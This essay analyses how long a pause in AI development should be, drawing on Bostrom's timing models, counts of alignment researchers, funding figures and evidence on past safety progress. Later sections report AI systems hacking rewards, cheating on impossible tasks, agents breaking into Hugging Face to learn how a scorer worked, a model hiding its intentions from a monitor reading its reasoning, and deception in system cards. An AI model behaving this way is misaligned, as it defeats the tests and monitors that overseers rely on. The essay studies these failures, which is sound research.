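If safety progress is fast, waiting a few years is enough, however people value their own futures. If progress is 1% a year, the best wait ranges from nothing to more than half a century, depending on how they value them. Alignment research can't settle that question, so the people who expect the slowest progress reach conclusions that depend most on something other than alignment.

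The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom concludes that they should generally prefer an earlier date. He adds that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best wait for society.

### If future generations count

All these results count only the people alive now. If a launch kills everyone, the modeled loss is their remaining years of life, excluding the billions of people who might have been born later. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not claim that counting only living people is the correct view, but that it might form part of a more plausible one.

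Many readers thought the omission made the results nearly useless for guiding policy. Jan Kulveit objected that even living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he had considered care for relatives, and that it works in both directions because people also want their parents to live. Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have told every past generation to gamble humanity's future on a very slim chance of immortality. A defender of the paper answered that most people do care mainly about the living. He cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

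Another reader pointed to a footnote that lets the probability of doom be read as the expected share of people who die. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants. Bostrom answered that his now-or-never calculation shows only when average life expectancy would rise, and that he did not mean it to show which risks are acceptable.

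Even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% annual progress, the best wait for people now alive is eight months, which gives them 1,120 years of expected life. Giving up a tenth of that allows a wait of 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen from about 19% to about 6%. In every case in the original table, the wait grew to at least four years.

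At the other extreme, only humanity's survival counts. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model of this kind by D. Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk from other disasters. If that risk is 0.1% a year and a launch today has a 50% chance of catastrophe, the best wait is about 170 years at 1% annual progress, 38 years at 10% and 8 years at 50%. The waits at the faster rates are two to four times as long as before, and at 1% the earlier answer was to launch at once.

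Rerunning the basic model each year would not postpone the launch forever, though one reader objected that it would. The reader argued that if the model gives a wait of three years now, it will give three again next year, because the living will again have 40 years left on average. But in the 10% example the right time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%, whatever the date, and a year of safety work brings that moment a year closer. The people in charge might still keep postponing the launch. Bostrom worries that those with influence will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

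### A burst of progress once the system exists

The basic model treats all years of safety work alike. Bostrom's more detailed version divides them according to whether AGI exists yet. (He uses the terms AGI and superintelligence without a sharp distinction.) He assumes moderate progress beforehand, then a "safety windfall" when researchers can finally study the system itself, and then a decline as they run out of easier problems. In one of his scenarios the stages are:

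| Stage | Length | Progress per year | Total cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is available | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| After that | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| From then on | no limit | 2% | 2% a year |

To find the effect of several stages, multiply the shares of risk that each one leaves. For the two stages of the burst, that is

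0.30^0.3 × 0.75 = 0.697 × 0.75 = 0.523

so 1.3 years of work cut the risk by about 48%. At the earlier rate of 5% a year, the same cut would take about 12.65 years, since 0.95^12.65 is also 0.523. The first 0.3 years alone, less than four months, are worth seven years of earlier work.

This is why the best pause in the detailed model is usually short. For a starting extinction risk of 50%, it ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and it is most often 1.3 years, the length of the burst. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the burst would bring the risk down to 26%. In this model, the average person now alive would still do better to accept that risk than to wait for the slow progress that follows.

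The model also covers cases in which developers can bring AGI forward. In one case, AGI would normally arrive in ten years, safety progress until then is 5% a year, and the starting risk is again 50%. The best plan for people now alive is to build it immediately and launch after 1.3 years. Waiting the ten years first raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 74% to 84%. But more than a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime, and the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 72% to 64%.

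Waiting would do less harm if medicine improved before launch. If death rates fell to the post-launch level as soon as AGI was available, the best pause in the scenario where AGI exists today would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. One critic complained that Bostrom admits such an advance would matter a great deal but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom does give a reason to expect no quick improvement, which is that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

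### What testing adds

Researchers might also use a pause to find out how dangerous a system is. In another model, the developers don't know the starting risk, which could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current true risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. The developers launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad.

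Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In the scenario with five years of earlier work at 5%, it raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases people do better on average than with a fixed pause, because the extra time goes to the systems that seem to need it. This is a reason not to choose ten years, or any other number, in advance.

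In this model, the tests are never systematically wrong, and a very dangerous system nearly always fails them. But a system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was launched might pass every time, and the developers would grow more confident without good reason. MIRI similarly objects that people can't fully test how a superintelligence behaves when it could really take over. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must be willing to act on a bad result.

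### Early years or late years

Bostrom justifies the burst by arguing that researchers are limited in what they can test before the dangerous system exists, because they don't know its algorithms or architecture. Once it exists, they can examine its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), look for ways it fails while they slowly raise its abilities, and use it to help with the research.

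In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used a similar premise to argue against a pause. She argued that alignment research depends on feedback from experiments, and that a pause would keep researchers from the more capable models they need to learn from. Leike's remark about working "on easy mode" suggests something similar. Bostrom's version of the premise supports a different policy, because he thinks a brief pause late in development could be very valuable.

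Soares accepts that some work will be easier when the systems are close to being built, but he replies that too little time will be left by then for work that must be done in sequence, however many researchers join.

The late pause may also be shorter than the model assumes. Bostrom is relatively favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, but he says that leads are currently a small number of months. At the fastest rate in his model, a developer with a three-month lead could cut the risk by about a quarter, but it would have no time for the second stage of the burst. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he thinks this would bring more dangers, including militarisation and a ban that becomes permanent.

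At Bostrom's own rates, early years of work still reduce the risk. Ten years of work before AGI becomes available cut it by 40% at a rate of 5% a year. At 10% a year, the higher rate in some of his scenarios, they cut it by 65%, which is more than the burst does. Ten years that begin when AGI becomes available cut it by 62%, but most of that reduction comes in the first 1.3 years.

Suppose governments can secure 11.3 years of delay in total and choose when to use them. Using all of it once the system exists reduces the risk by 63%. Using ten years beforehand and keeping 1.3 for the burst reduces it by 69%, with the same number of deaths from other causes during the wait. The early years reduce the risk more as long as progress before AGI is faster than about 3.5% a year. Belrose's argument implies slower progress than that, at least in years when the models do not improve, while Soares's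 implies that theorists could use those years well.

This comparison relies on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that early progress continues at the same rate into the tenth year, though in a real halt researchers might run out of things to learn from the existing models. The second is that the burst is just as large after ten more years of preparation. Nobody can observe its size in advance, and it could be smaller if researchers had already solved the easier problems, or larger if they had developed better tools and theories to apply to the new system.

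If the burst is real, a pause after AGI becomes available matters a great deal, even if it lasts only a few months. Scher and colleagues' ten-year halt can't replace it, because that halt would begin before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. In Bostrom's terms, it would extend the period before the burst. Its benefit would add to that of a late pause, unless the halt made governments less willing to agree to the later pause.

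### A stage when safety work matters most

The most valuable time could also come somewhat before AGI or superintelligence, when safety work is needed most. A weak model can't do much harm even if it is badly aligned. Once people have handed the research over to AI systems they can trust, an extra year of human effort may add little. Between these two stages, AI may be capable enough to escape human control or produce more capable successors, while nobody yet has good grounds to trust it. An extra year at that point might be worth several years earlier or later.

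This argument depends on when mistakes become dangerous and how much of the research people still have to do themselves. It could hold even if the most capable models aren't the best ones to study. It is also compatible with early theoretical work, since researchers who reached the critical stage with a good theory would need less time there.

Bostrom points out that during a long stop at that stage, systems close to AGI could still help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or set off a major war. If these dangers doubled the yearly death rate, the best pause in the scenario where AGI exists today with an 80% risk would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years. An earlier halt would avoid some of this danger, because nobody would have built those systems.

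People would also have to recognise the stage while they could still act. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. But if they wait, capabilities may rise so quickly that the critical stage lasts only a few months, too short a time to negotiate an international pause that has not already been prepared.

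## How fast the field has grown

The number of alignment researchers has been growing quickly, so the tenth year of a halt could contain several times as much research as the first. The models so far mostly hold that number fixed.

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count part-time workers as fractions of full-time ones) in technical work and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the figures at about 600 and 500. The technical figures include alignment and neighbouring work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

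For the second count, McAleese listed about 70 technical organisations and made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's staff, based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. His estimates for the organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). He also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and technical staff by 21%.

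The two headcounts alone imply faster growth, about 26% a year (300 × 1.26³ ≈ 600). The curve gives a lower rate partly because it includes the slow years before 2020. McAleese also used each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the field, compared with about 50 in the data, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

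But 26% may be too high, because the second list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missed in the first count. The 2025 entries for organisations active in 2022 add up to 386 people, and growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year. That figure is probably too low, since many of these organisations must have been smaller in 2022. 21% is a reasonable middle value, though the data are rough. Growth of 16% to 26% would bring the field to between 700 and 760 people in late 2026.

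Research on AI capabilities seems to be growing faster than safety research. Another reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the capabilities field grows 30–40% a year. At 35%, the number of capabilities researchers would grow twentyfold in a decade, while the number of safety researchers, growing at 21%, would increase less than sevenfold.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

McAleese's list leaves out many people who work on safety only some of the time. About 125 of his 604 belong to university groups, nearly all of which have a known focus on safety. A professor who studies why models fail on unfamiliar data without calling it AI safety would not appear. Such people could easily outnumber those on the list. If 20,000 academics each spent 5% of their time on relevant problems, they would add 1,000 full-time equivalents, although it's hard to say how much of that work would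 help with superintelligence.

Safety staff at the AI companies are just as hard to count. McAleese estimates 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, based partly on the companies' published research. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column, reports much higher numbers from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. After searching LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, with 119 of them at Anthropic. Its broad definition included temporary fellows and people who look for security bugs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still called the estimates too low, but declined to give their own.

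Some researchers think far fewer people work on the hardest problem, aligning superintelligence. *PSA*, published in 2026 by two people who work in other parts of AI safety, claimed that "almost nobody" works on it directly. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. They wrote that most of the field does less direct work, such as measuring what models can do, limiting the damage a misaligned model could cause, or advising governments. They later admitted that their original title was needlessly provocative and that the line between direct and less direct work is debatable.

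One reply put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. That count included people who study how to supervise models on tasks humans can't easily check, how training carries over to new situations, and what happens inside neural networks. Another reply asked why *PSA* counted ARC's speculative approach to interpretability but nobody who builds on existing interpretability methods. A third distinguished methods that would work at any level of capability from methods for the first superintelligences. Methods for the first superintelligences might be much easier to find, and they might be enough if those systems could align their successors.

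These people mostly agree about who is doing what, but they disagree about whether work on today's models will help with much more capable ones. Those who expect it to help can count a few hundred alignment researchers, while those who don't may find only a few dozen.

| Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| People working directly on superintelligence, by the strictest standard | "almost nobody" |
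| People doing direct alignment work, including on current models | a few hundred |
| Safety staff at four AI companies, broadly defined | 373 |
| Technical staff on McAleese's list | 604 |
| The same, if he missed as many people as one reader suspects | 900–1,200 |
| Technical and non-technical staff together | about 1,100 |

The growth rate also depends on which researchers are counted. The serial work Soares describes is mostly theoretical, and McAleese's list has very few theorists. The groups McAleese puts under agent foundations (the theory of what agents and their goals are), together with ARC, shrank from 21 people in 2022 to 12 in 2025, mainly because MIRI, with ten researchers, moved from technical work to advocacy in 2024. These counts are crude and miss theorists elsewhere, including those at Google DeepMind, but they give no reason to think that theoretical work has been growing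 at 21% a year.

### Money has grown faster than staff

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount. At 26% a year, staff would have grown by only about 60% over those two years.

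Other funders are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen of them, which together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are likely to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money passes between funders and is counted twice, and several 2026 figures are targets or guesses. Some of the money also goes to policy work. But even if the totals were far off, funding would still be growing much faster than McAleese's headcount.

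The field probably has more trouble finding people than finding money. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on what it can do. It took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, but the institute will need much longer to recruit them and teach them the subject. Coefficient also favours spending early because organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more to them than money in two years.

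Some of the new money will go to things other than hiring. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which has ten people on McAleese's list. If Redwood stayed that size, it would have about $3.5 million a year for each of them. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to grow, but also to plan for higher salaries and larger computing budgets. A sixfold rise in funding may therefore bring far less than a sixfold rise in the number of researchers.

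### Ten years of growth

If the field starts a ten-year halt with 600 people and grows by 21% a year, hiring steadily throughout, it ends with about 4,000 people and has done about 18,000 researcher-years of work. With no growth, it would do 6,000. The other rows use the lower and higher growth rates implied by McAleese's counts.

| Growth per year | People after ten years | Researcher-years | Share done in the last five years |
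|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 16% | 2,600 | 13,800 | 68% |
| 21% | 4,000 | 18,000 | 72% |
| 26% | 6,100 | 23,600 | 76% |

If alignment research divides perfectly among people, the later years of a growing field contribute far more than the early ones. At 21% growth a year, the tenth year adds about 3,700 researcher-years, compared with about 660 in the first. Extending a five-year halt to ten years would more than triple the total work done, from 5,000 researcher-years to 18,000.

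Growth adds much less if extra researchers get in each other's way. With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, ten years of 21% growth produce as much progress as today's 600 people would make in about 17 years. With an exponent of 0.2, they produce about 12 years' worth, and the tenth year produces only 40% more than the first. If the work is entirely serial, the growth adds nothing. In Soares's example, theoretical work that takes 25 years and starts at the beginning of a ten-year halt would still need 15 more years when the halt ended, whether the field had 600 people or 4,000.

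Headcount growth alone is therefore a poor argument for a long halt. If alignment research can be done in parallel, hiring the same people sooner would also achieve a great deal. If it must be done in sequence, the field's growth won't make the later years more productive.

### Recruitment during a halt

The table assumes that a halt would leave recruitment unchanged, which may be wrong. If a field of 600 people shrank by 10% a year, it would do about 3,700 researcher-years of work in a decade, about a fifth of what it would do if it grew by 21% a year. Governments have never enforced a halt of this kind, so all the evidence on how it would affect recruitment is indirect.

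Growth might slow during a halt because people would lose interest. On McAleese's list, 40% of the technical staff work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This fits the idea that visible AI progress draws people into safety work, although more money and better training programmes could also explain it. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency partly to rapid progress in capabilities and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies. It also says that most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off, so a halt would not remove all its reasons to give.

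The AI industry also provides some of the field's salaries, grants and computing power, though probably not most of its grants. Only about 90 of the 604 people on McAleese's list work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, although the Glass.ai count suggests that the companies pay for many more. In Manifund's table, the OpenAI Foundation accounts for about $250 million of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a ban on more capable models could reduce that stake's value. More than half of the total comes from Coefficient, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

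Computing power may be more exposed to a halt. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute. The effects of a halt are hard to predict. It would weaken some of these companies' reasons to contribute, but it might also leave them with chips they could no longer use to train larger models, and they might let alignment researchers use those chips more cheaply.

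Governments could replace some of the money. The UK institute is already the largest employer on McAleese's list, with 50 people. A government willing to enforce a halt would presumably have a strong reason to fund the research that might end the halt.

A halt could also free capable researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers far exceeded supply, and that Google DeepMind was contractually barring some of its researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. If companies no longer needed them to build more capable models, alignment organisations could hire some more easily. Many would have to change subjects anyway under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which also restricts research into better algorithms.

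The four companies in the Mint column have more than 10,600 employees whom Glass.ai did not count as safety staff. If one in twenty moved to alignment, the field would gain about 530 people and nearly double. At that size, it would do about 11,300 researcher-years of work in a decade. But many of these employees aren't researchers, and the companies would still need people to sell and maintain existing models. The best capabilities researchers might also prefer other well-paid technical work. We can infer from the competition for them that they are scarce, but not how many would choose alignment.

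### New people and finished work

A researcher-year from a newcomer is usually worth less than one from an experienced researcher. If nobody leaves and staff grow by 21% a year, about 44% of the field at any time will have joined within the last three years. If newcomers get half as much done as others during those three years, the 18,000 researcher-years would be worth about 14,000 from experienced people, before subtracting the time senior researchers spend teaching. If the work needs five years of preparation, as a lot of theoretical work might, 61% of the field would still be learning.

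A field that stopped growing would have fewer researchers than one that kept growing, but they would be more experienced. By the fourth year of a halt, everyone in the field would have worked there for at least three years. Under these assumptions, it would still do less total work than the growing field, but the gap in work would be smaller than the gap in headcount.

Headcounts also measure the input to research, not its output. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts AI companies' publications instead, but warns that the connection between publication counts and what really matters is dubious. One reply to *PSA* points out that people who make commercial models more honest learn a lot about supervising AI but don't publish what they learn.

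## What past years of alignment research produced

Researchers can't measure how much alignment progress a typical year has brought, because they have no score that rises only when models become better aligned. Developers publish results on dozens of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but many of those results also improve when a model simply becomes more capable.

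In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks track their general capability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68.

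| Safety benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowing everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups of people alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
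| Sycophancy | not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability. If TruthfulQA scores rise over two years, they might have risen about as much without any alignment research. If capability development halted, such scores would probably level off, even if alignment researchers were learning a great deal. Sycophancy, by contrast, gets worse as models become more capable, so a score that stays flat for several years could be the result of a lot of successful work.

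A correlation across models doesn't show what caused it. The developers with the most computing power also tend to have the largest safety teams, so some of the link might come from better safety training. But Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.70 between TruthfulQA scores and capability among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. Capability alone probably explains much of the improvement on that benchmark.

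Later studies support part of this finding and add another difficulty. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had more in common with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same quality. Two benchmarks for the same safety quality often ranked models in quite different orders. How a benchmark collected and scored answers predicted its results better than the quality it was supposed to measure. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so progress on one benchmark often meant a loss on another. Desai and colleagues note that a quality such as fairness may have several parts that needn't improve together, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

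Results from safety tests of AI agents, which act rather than just answer, are also hard to combine. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these tests. In one, models judge whether records of past agent behaviour are unsafe, and always answering "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look safe. The safest of 18 models by that measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings.

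Wang and colleagues also found that the link with capability depends on the metric and on which models are in the sample. One correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when they expanded the sample from nine models to twenty. We therefore can't calculate an average yearly rate of progress from general safety scores for 2020 and 2026. Tracking particular problems is more informative.

### Reward hacking

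A system hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed this as one of five research problems and gave the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera. Later that year, OpenAI described a real case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. A program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets, repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher than human players.

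Nine years later, reward hacking was still common. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did it in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, though in fewer than 1% on a broader set. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reported that the model cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks, even though it had been instructed to say if a task could not be done.

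In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Researchers did learn things in between. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model could catch many hacks by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when they penalised the first model for suspicious thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anthropic researchers found that learning to hack could make a model misbehave in other ways, and that telling it during training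 that hacking was acceptable reduced this effect.

None of these experiments was possible in 2016, because no model could write out its reasoning or do long programming tasks. Progress on reward hacking seems to have depended more on new models than on the passage of time. The new models also made the problem worse, since they could find more ways to cheat. The published rates don't show whether the progress has outweighed the added cheating, because METR's research tasks, Anthropic's impossible tasks and the OpenAI evaluation are different tests.

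### Robustness to adversarial inputs

The best yearly record comes from a neighbouring field, adversarial robustness. In 2013 researchers showed that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer. People have tried to prevent this ever since, using a standard test based on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still gets right under attack. A model with ordinary training gets about 95% right normally and none under attack.

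RobustBench keeps the public leaderboard, and it scores older models with the same modern attacks as newer ones. These are the best results by year of publication:

| Year | Best new model | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | no new entry | 73.7% |

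*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reports the record score, found that people label about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. A perfect score isn't possible because, in roughly a tenth of cases, the attack changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. From 2018 to 2024, researchers closed about 65% of the gap between 44% and human level. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came in the first two years. Since 2020 the record has risen by about two points a year, and at that pace reaching 90% would take another eight years.

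The later gains also owed a lot to work done elsewhere. The record models of 2023 and 2024 were trained on 50 million and 300 million artificial images, made with generators that other people had built for other purposes. The 2024 paper also used more computing power than its predecessors. But computing power can't simply replace years of research. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves robust models less than ordinary ones.

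Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 points. A developer might reasonably decide not to use robust models for that reason.

The field had plenty of researchers. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, counts more than 3,000 papers on the topic in its project description, whose latest news item dates from May 2022. By then the record had risen by 22.5 points, so the field had published more than 130 papers for each point. This ratio is crude, because many of the papers dealt with new attacks, other kinds of data or theory. But many of the proposed defences also didn't work. Four of those on the leaderboard from 2019 and 2020 get fewer than 1.5% of pictures right under attack, and major conferences had accepted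 two of them.

In a 2019 lecture, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compared progress in robustness with progress in image generation. Generated pictures had improved spectacularly in three years, while six years of work on robustness looked much less impressive. He listed defences from leading conferences year by year and marked them "broken".

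In 2020 Carlini described in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* how he and three colleagues had checked whether defences had improved over the previous two years. He had expected the answer to be "undeniably". They broke all thirteen defences they examined. Most of the inventors knew they should test their defences against attackers who understood how they worked, and had tried to, but their tests were inadequate.

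Carlini has since warned alignment researchers, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that in ten years they may be where his field is now if they follow the same path. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, argues that the move to large language models has made the field's problems harder. Nobody can define a harmful answer, or the full range of prompts an attacker might try, as precisely as researchers can define the correct label for a picture of a dog and a numerical limit on how much an attacker may change it.

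This is discouraging evidence about what more years or more people would achieve. Robustness is much better defined than alignment and has had thousands of papers, and it still isn't solved. A large workforce evidently didn't guarantee fast progress while researchers couldn't tell working defences from broken ones. A good common test became available in 2020, but that hasn't been enough either, because progress was slower afterwards than before. We can't tell why the leaderboard has no entries after 2024. The remaining problem may have become too hard, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

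### MIRI's mathematical programme

MIRI's work depended least on new models. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the programme in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and most of it needed no AI system. Its questions included how a program should estimate the truth of a mathematical statement that it has no time to prove, and how it should decide what to do when others can predict its decision by reading its code. They also included how a program could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and what would make the program accept correction.

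The best-known result is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. It describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and, given unlimited time, gets them right in a precise sense. The paper answered a question that had seemed very difficult, but no real computer could use the procedure for anything practical.

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work, most of which it kept private. At the end of 2020 it told its supporters that this work had largely failed, because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. By its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI had concluded that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it put policy and public communication first.

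These years are the closest past example of the serial theoretical work that Soares thinks alignment needs. They are weak evidence that such work produces results at a steady rate. In about six years, a small group produced some theorems but no method that anyone could apply to a real system. Someone who believes that some pieces of the work take 25 years would have expected that, though. MIRI's own explanation is also about the race with capabilities, so it doesn't imply that more time would have been useless, and MIRI now argues for a halt partly for this reason. The episode does show that a theoretical programme can run for years before its leaders know whether it will lead to anything useful, and the same could happen during a halt.

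### Reading what happens inside a model

Interpretability has made the clearest progress of the four. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) described what individual neurons do in an image classifier. Some responded to curves, and the network combined detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars. The researchers had to work this out piece by piece, and many neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things.

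Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic worked around that obstacle in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) by training a second network to separate the mixed signals in a very small language model. They extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, many with a recognisable meaning such as DNA sequences or legal language. The following year, Anthropic extracted millions of features from a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, it identified candidate rhymes before beginning the second line. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

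By 2026 developers were using these tools to check models before release. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model that worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem but kept writing a different one, which faulty training data had rewarded. The researchers examined the model's internals to investigate why. Such checks are useful, but they fall far short of identifying a model's aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that features of the 2023 kind were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, and the team moved much of its effort to other work.

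New models played a smaller part here than in the work on reward hacking. *Zoom In* studied a six-year-old classifier from 2014. One of the best-known explanations of a language model's behaviour, published in 2022, concerned the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. *Towards Monosemanticity* used a toy model built for the purpose. These cases suggest that researchers can keep making discoveries from a fixed set of models for years as methods improve, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the later years of a halt.

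But money and staff mattered as well, since extracting millions of features takes a great deal of computing power. And researchers can find in an old model only what it contains. They may have more to learn from GPT-2 about how networks store grammar, but they couldn't use it to study how a model conceals a plan.

In his review of alignment proposals, Soares welcomed interpretability research but doubted that its goals were ambitious enough. He wrote that it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on the difficult concepts of a much more capable AI and gave people enough understanding to point that AI at a goal they had chosen. He thought researchers were aiming at easier targets and could keep making progress without ever reaching the harder ones.

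### What developers report about their own models

System cards supply the most direct year-by-year comparisons, and most of those in 2025 showed improvement. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the model's reasoning showed signs of deception in 2.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% for o3. OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, to train o3 to follow written rules against deceiving its users. Covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

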